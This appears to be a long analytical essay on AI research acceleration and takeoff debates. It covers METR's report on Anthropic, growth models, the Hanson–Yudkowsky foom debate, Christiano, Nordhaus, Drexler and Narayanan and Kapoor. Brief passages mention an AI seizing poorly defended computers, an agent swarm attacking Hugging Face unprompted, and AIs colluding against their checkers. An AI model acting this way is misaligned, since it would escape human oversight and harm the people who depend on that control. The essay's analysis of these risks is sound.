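METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, includes METR's warning that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain how to fit the evidence together.

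Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't test the 80% figure without those details. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models and free use of them.

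Even the index may overstate the acceleration. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress on those may be faster than on the rest of research. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If a normal pace would have been 25% higher, the acceleration would be a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.9. METR also lists reasons to suspect that the index understates the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects.

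It is easier to check public data for an acceleration in AI progress than to find its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method can therefore speed up progress even if AI did little of the research behind it.

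Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Those models are the evidence most likely to change a sceptic's mind, but sceptics can't inspect them. Mowshowitz also points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

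### Could the loop sustain itself?

Doubling the pace of AI research would not by itself amount to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and his co-authors define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI making AI progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. They note that most technologies have some kind of feedback loop, and that some writers have wrongly treated full automation of AI research as enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They derive the condition for such acceleration from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%.

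The growth model from the last section can show how such a condition works. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when AI software becomes 1% more efficient, with the number of people and computers unchanged. Research effort then grows as A^s, and

growth rate of A = c × A^(sλ−β)

Progress keeps accelerating if sλ is greater than β, which is the same as s × r being greater than 1. With full automation s is 1, and the condition is the familiar one that r must exceed 1. With partial automation the bar is higher:

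| Returns to research (r) | Value of s needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | More than 0.28 |
| 1.2 | More than 0.83 |
| 0.7 | Impossible, even with full automation |

This is also why METR's result doesn't settle the matter. As companies hand more of their research to AI, s rises, and that alone can speed up progress even if s × r stays below 1. In that case, the extra speed would begin to fade once they had handed over all they could. Someone who measured the pace halfway through would see the same acceleration whether or not s × r stayed below 1.

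The technology writer Ramez Naam calculated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it was to sustain itself. By that estimate, each improvement in Good's chain reaction would lead to only 0.1 to 0.2 others on average, so 100 improvements made by people would lead to another 11 to 25.

METR's central figures imply a stronger loop. If AI has raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one, 172 improvements now arrive in the time 100 used to take, and each leads on average to about 0.42 others. To sustain itself, the loop would then need to be about 2.4 times stronger, rather than five to ten times. The comparison is rough, because it treats all of AI's help as the result of earlier improvements in AI, and Naam may have measured strength differently.

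Naam's other reasons, as Noahpinion summarises them, are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that research has diminishing returns, and that faster progress will need exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. METR's later report weakens that last point if its private data are sound. In another post, Naam argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a swarm can do important work, but not that the swarm needed to be so large.

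The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before. They conclude from their economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

As with computer chips, an explosion is possible even if new ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency doubles, fully automated research would supply twice the effort, so progress would accelerate if keeping up the same pace took less than twice the effort. If r is 1.2, it takes about 1.8 times as much, and progress would accelerate. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much, and progress would slow. Rising costs alone can't show whether the required effort more than doubles each time, especially since much of the money pays for computers.

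METR also looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is weak evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments will soon halt research. METR's understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more details, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

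### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's current limits to disappear quickly. He notes that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later the Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's agents was announced. He thinks AI does best where people can check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, as in mathematics and competitive programming. In such fields, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He argues that AI research is the same kind of field, with many easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough to combine ideas from neighbouring areas.

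Patel expects progress to get radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers. He estimates that today's AIs already work about ten times as fast as people. They can also work all 168 hours of the week, which is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour week. Together, these would let an AI do about 42 times as much work as a person, close to Patel's figure of 50.

His comparison is strongest for narrow questions, such as whether a change lets a model reach the same score with less training, because an AI can try the change and measure the result. Mathematicians complained that the Navier–Stokes proof taught them almost nothing, but that would matter less here. A better training method improves the next model even if nobody understands why it works, although that lack of understanding would be alarming for other reasons. However, testing an idea about large models may require training one,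 whereas a computer can check a formal proof without building anything.

Other research questions have no score. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

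Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors may not be neutral judges of a rival attempt. Still, if agents can build and run everything but an expert rejects the work they produce, they seem to lack something other than programming skill. The result also agrees with McCandlish's reading of METR's report, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Patel could answer that AI was bad at mathematics until shortly before it became very good at it, and companies have released stronger models since the test.

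### Findings that would move each side

According to The Decoder, METR has said that a controlled experiment comparing the same researchers' work with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise. A large gain would undermine the view that AI saves time only on minor chores. If the researchers got little more done with AI, it would be hard to believe that AI had caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. The experiment would have to count finished research, because researchers can produce more lines of code without finishing more research.

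Judging whether the loop can sustain itself also requires tracking the pace of research as automation spreads. If Anthropic's pace kept rising for two more years while its staff and computing power grew no faster than before, Naam's estimate would look far too low, and Garicano and Imas would have to explain why harder ideas had not slowed the company down. If Claude came to lead nearly all the research but the pace stayed at about twice the old one, or fell back, those who expect an explosion should conclude that automation had produced a single large gain.

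The test by Kirgis and colleagues would be easier to repeat. If Patel is right, newer agents should soon produce results that experts accept. Preferably, those experts wouldn't know whether a person or a machine did the work. If agents kept improving at mathematics but repeatedly failed this test on many papers, that would suggest AI research is less like mathematics than he thinks.

Outsiders may be able to check part of METR's report sooner. The Indian Express lists three of the unreleased models behind it, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. If Anthropic releases them, anyone can use public tests to check whether they are as far ahead of the old trend as METR found. The results would confirm or undermine the acceleration, but they wouldn't test the guess that AI caused 80% of it.

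## One transition or many changes

Most advocates of a positive singularity assume that there will be one decisive transition to get right. Yudkowsky wanted the first self-improving AI to be friendly because he expected it to far surpass every rival. But AI research could instead speed up at many companies at once, with none far enough ahead to decide the future alone.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

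In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, which later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the book, "foom" means an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes those tools can then be used to improve the first ones. UberTool plans to put a set of tools through many such rounds in secret, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

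The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own inventions, yet it never became radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team, because he thought tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

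Yudkowsky preferred older precedents, the first life on Earth and the human brain, because in both cases the newcomer took over. He thought farming, one of Hanson's examples, set too low a standard. In his view, Engelbart failed because better tools left his team with the same brains, so each round of work did too little to improve the next. He added that an AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then keep other AIs out.

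Hanson accepted that some innovations had produced a single winner, as when our form of life seems to have eliminated every other. But he thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. In his account, the winner's lead is larger when a few design choices are crucial, and smaller when competitors copy one another or share standards. The lead also shrinks when competitors supply one another, because the winner's suppliers then share its gains.

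### What the AI industry bears out

In 2026 the industry looks more like Hanson's picture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all train leading models, and xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies compete with them. In May 2026 the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that adversaries, especially states, could match the best AI within months.

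Insights also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and described its methods. Even work on the Navier–Stokes proof began with rumours of other people's results.

Yudkowsky was right that a few general methods would go a very long way, since the same model can now write, program and prove theorems. But he had once expected a small team with deep theoretical insight to build such a system, whereas the leaders are large companies that spend billions on chips. Hanson didn't foresee this either, because he thought copying human brains into computers was a more likely route.

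None of this shows what would happen if AI research began to sustain its own acceleration. Suppose that two companies' software doubles in efficiency every six months and one company is three months ahead. Its software stays about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. Now suppose that AI does all the research, the returns to research are 1.2, and the first doubling still takes six months. When the leader's software has improved a thousandfold, it is about three times as efficient as the rival's, and after a millionfold improvement it is about 34 times as efficient. So a small lead could become a large one if the rival learned nothing from the leader, though Hanson would expect it to learn a lot.

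### Christiano's slow takeoff

A takeoff can also be "slow" and still transform the economy. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

The world economy would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. It now grows by roughly 3% a year. At that rate, doubling takes more than two decades, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be unprecedented in modern history.

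Christiano thinks the disagreement is mostly about the years before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects a slow takeoff, in which weaker AI will have radically transformed the world by the time powerful AGI arrives. He expects AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could double it in a year.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out a difficulty with this. Suppose that human output stays constant and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1% of human output to equal it, so world output grows by 98% and the takeoff narrowly fails Christiano's test. If AI output grew tenfold every year, the world economy would grow by only an eighth in the four years before it doubled in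 one. This is a reason not to infer a slow takeoff from smooth progress in AI, since smooth progress can still produce a sudden economic acceleration with little warning.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for such a warning in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he used "singularity" to mean a boundary after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. He thought the key question was how easily information could replace conventional inputs such as labour.

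Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when firms can replace one input with another fairly easily. Suppose that information and conventional inputs start out equally important, and information then grows a thousandfold while the rest stays constant:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Share of income earned by information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 96 times as high | Rises from 50% to 80% |
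| 0.8 | 8 times as high, and never more than 16 | Falls from 50% to 15% |

The share of income that goes to capital, which includes computers and software, is a useful sign of whether information can replace workers. If it can, that share should climb towards 100%. Otherwise, the scarce human input becomes more valuable.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a simulation in which Nordhaus used an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25 and let technology make capital 10% more effective every year. Growth accelerated even though the pace of innovation stayed constant. Steady progress could therefore produce an economic singularity without an intelligence explosion, if machines are good enough substitutes for people.

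Nordhaus drew six predictions from his model, and the data contradicted four of them. Productivity growth, for example, should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing. Capital's share of national income was also far from 100%, since workers in the United States still receive more than half. According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that a singularity would not happen before 2100.

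Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so his tests don't measure the effects of today's models. More recent figures still look ordinary. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

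These are good reasons to doubt that an economic singularity has begun, but weaker reasons to rule one out for 2100, or even 2035. In the tenfold example, the same statistics would look fairly normal until shortly before the economy doubled.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there would be a single AI to worry about. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a mind that pursues its own goals. He started instead from how people develop AI and what it does for them, which is to provide services by performing tasks.

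He called his alternative "comprehensive AI services". One system might translate, another design chips and another test software. If services could cover every task, including the development of new services, together they would have the generality people expect from AGI, and nobody would need to build one agent that did everything. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that agents would be useful products of this technology but not its centre, and argued that services were the short path to superintelligence.

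On this view, AI can still improve AI, but it does so within a research process that has many separate parts, and people can inspect the work as it passes from one part to the next.

The industry has moved partly in the direction he described. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim because Google had not released the code or the prompt, which ran to thousands of lines. Still, the agents had specialised roles, and one was assigned to catch cheating. But such agents usually run on the same general-purpose models, not on thousands of separate systems. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a swarm of agents can also work together on something nobody requested. Dividing work among many AIs makes it easier to check only if the AIs don't cooperate against the people checking it.

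### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed account of gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

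They separate several stages that often merge in talk of a takeoff. Narayanan illustrated them in a keynote of July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026):

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Scientists work out the principles of electromagnetism | Models improve rapidly |
| Products | Companies make electrical appliances | Companies make coding agents |
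| Early use | Factory owners replace the steam engine and keep the old layout | Programmers learn which ways of using agents work |
| Adaptation | Owners reorganise factories around the assembly line | Hardly begun, even here |

Electric power did little for factories while it only replaced steam. Owners took about 40 years to work out that they could put power wherever they wanted it and rearrange the building. They also had to change how they trained and hired people. Narayanan expects AI to need similar reorganisation, and says that AI companies can't do it for everyone else, just as electric utilities couldn't redesign factories.

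The pace of change depends heavily on institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also distinguish between having access to a technology and using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

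That example also shows that some barriers to adoption may be much lower than they look. They also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. OpenAI removed the obstacle with a product change, and its users didn't have to learn anything. A hospital or a court can't change its procedures that easily.

### Their critics, and what they have revised

The blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research soon leads to superintelligence. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement. They replied that such self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI, such as the need to complete clinical trials and amend laws, lie outside the AI.

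They also disagreed about how far machines can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that people can use AI too. This is a fair reply, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because if a forecaster with an AI beats an AI alone, it is still unclear how much the forecaster contributed.

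Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not of safety, because AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. They conceded in response that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company first. They argue that safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They would rather governments strengthened society's defences than tried to stop AI from spreading, because AI has no physical bottleneck, as nuclear weapons do with enriched uranium. They also warned that governments that neglect these defences may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

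Narayanan and Kapoor used to think the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast was just a bias, but they now think there is a real reason for it. In the past, people had years to get used to a technology before they could afford it, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and they must immediately decide whether to use it.

Their position on self-improvement has softened too. In 2025 they rejected fast takeoff, but admitted in a footnote that if self-improvement were achieved, their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong. In the 2026 keynote Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, perhaps from self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

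In September 2026 Narayanan, a leading defender of gradual change, singled out one transition as a risk. Commenting on Anthropic's index of automated research, he wrote that even complete automation of tasks would leave people the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify. He thought the need for this human work was slowing AI down but also keeping people in control. That control could break down if AI built its successors entirely without people, so he suggested that governments regulate that process instead of limiting computing power.

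### A goal without a moment

If a single AI will soon control everything, nearly all the work of making a singularity positive has to be done before the AI takes control. Its designers have to give it the right goals, or the right procedure for finding them, and they may get only one try. Everyone else can do little except influence the designers.

If AI brings many gradual changes, there is no single transition to get right. Success is then more like public health, where people have to keep noticing harms, assigning responsibility and changing the rules. Reaching a milestone such as human-level AI doesn't show whether they are doing this well. More people can contribute, since a judge or a union leader may matter as much as a programmer. A bad law or a faulty model need not be fatal if somebody can repeal or replace it. Altman's gentle singularity is partly like this, but he still expects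 superintelligence.

Having many developers doesn't guarantee that mistakes stay small. The leaks and shared standards that Hanson describes stop one company from pulling ahead, but they also spread its errors. If every developer copies a training method with a hidden flaw, a dozen competing AIs could fail in the same way at the same time.

### Slow changes that nobody can undo

Gradual change can be permanent too. A language may die over three generations, as parents choose to raise their children in a more useful one. Any family could have chosen differently, but once the last speaker dies, nobody can bring the language back as it was.

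Something similar could happen to human control. Suppose that officials hand over 5% of their remaining decisions to AI each year because AI makes them better and more cheaply. No year would look decisive, and each step would be easy to reverse at the time, but AI would be making half the decisions after about 14 years. By then the people who knew how to make those decisions might have retired, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might pay less attention to their wishes.

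*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* takes this worry further, arguing that AI will probably bring about a point of no return before world economic growth accelerates. Control over weapons, computers or public opinion may matter long before it shows up in economic output. If so, Christiano's test and Nordhaus's statistics could both still be reassuring after it was too late to change course.

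Going slowly still has an advantage, because people are more likely to correct a mistake if they have ten years to notice it than if they have ten days. But they need to keep the means of correcting it, for instance by making sure that some staff can still do a job without AI and have the authority to take the job back.

### Does the explosion matter?

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says he thinks people argue too much about whether there will be one. He reasons that an explosion will happen if it is possible, because governments might slow AI down but would never stop it completely. Halving the pace of progress might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also doubts that safety research could keep up once the explosion began, since the AI would be deciding its own alignment.

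A few more years would be very valuable if researchers used them to give an AI goals it would keep as it improved itself, which was the point of Friendly AI. Smith may be right that the researchers would fail, but he doesn't show it.

His other argument is stronger. Hardly anyone calls AI's rapid progress up to the Navier–Stokes proof an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present steady pace, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Disproving the intelligence explosion would still leave open the question of how people should live with such machines.

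Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI must produce smooth economic change. A technology often does little for a business until it is good enough to adopt, and then transforms the business quickly. He calls these jumps "little local Singularities". They are compatible with Narayanan's 40 years of electrification. If AI transformed forty equally large industries one at a time, each within a single year, only a fortieth of the economy would change in any year. Change would look gradual in the national figures, but the people in each industry would have about a year to adapt.
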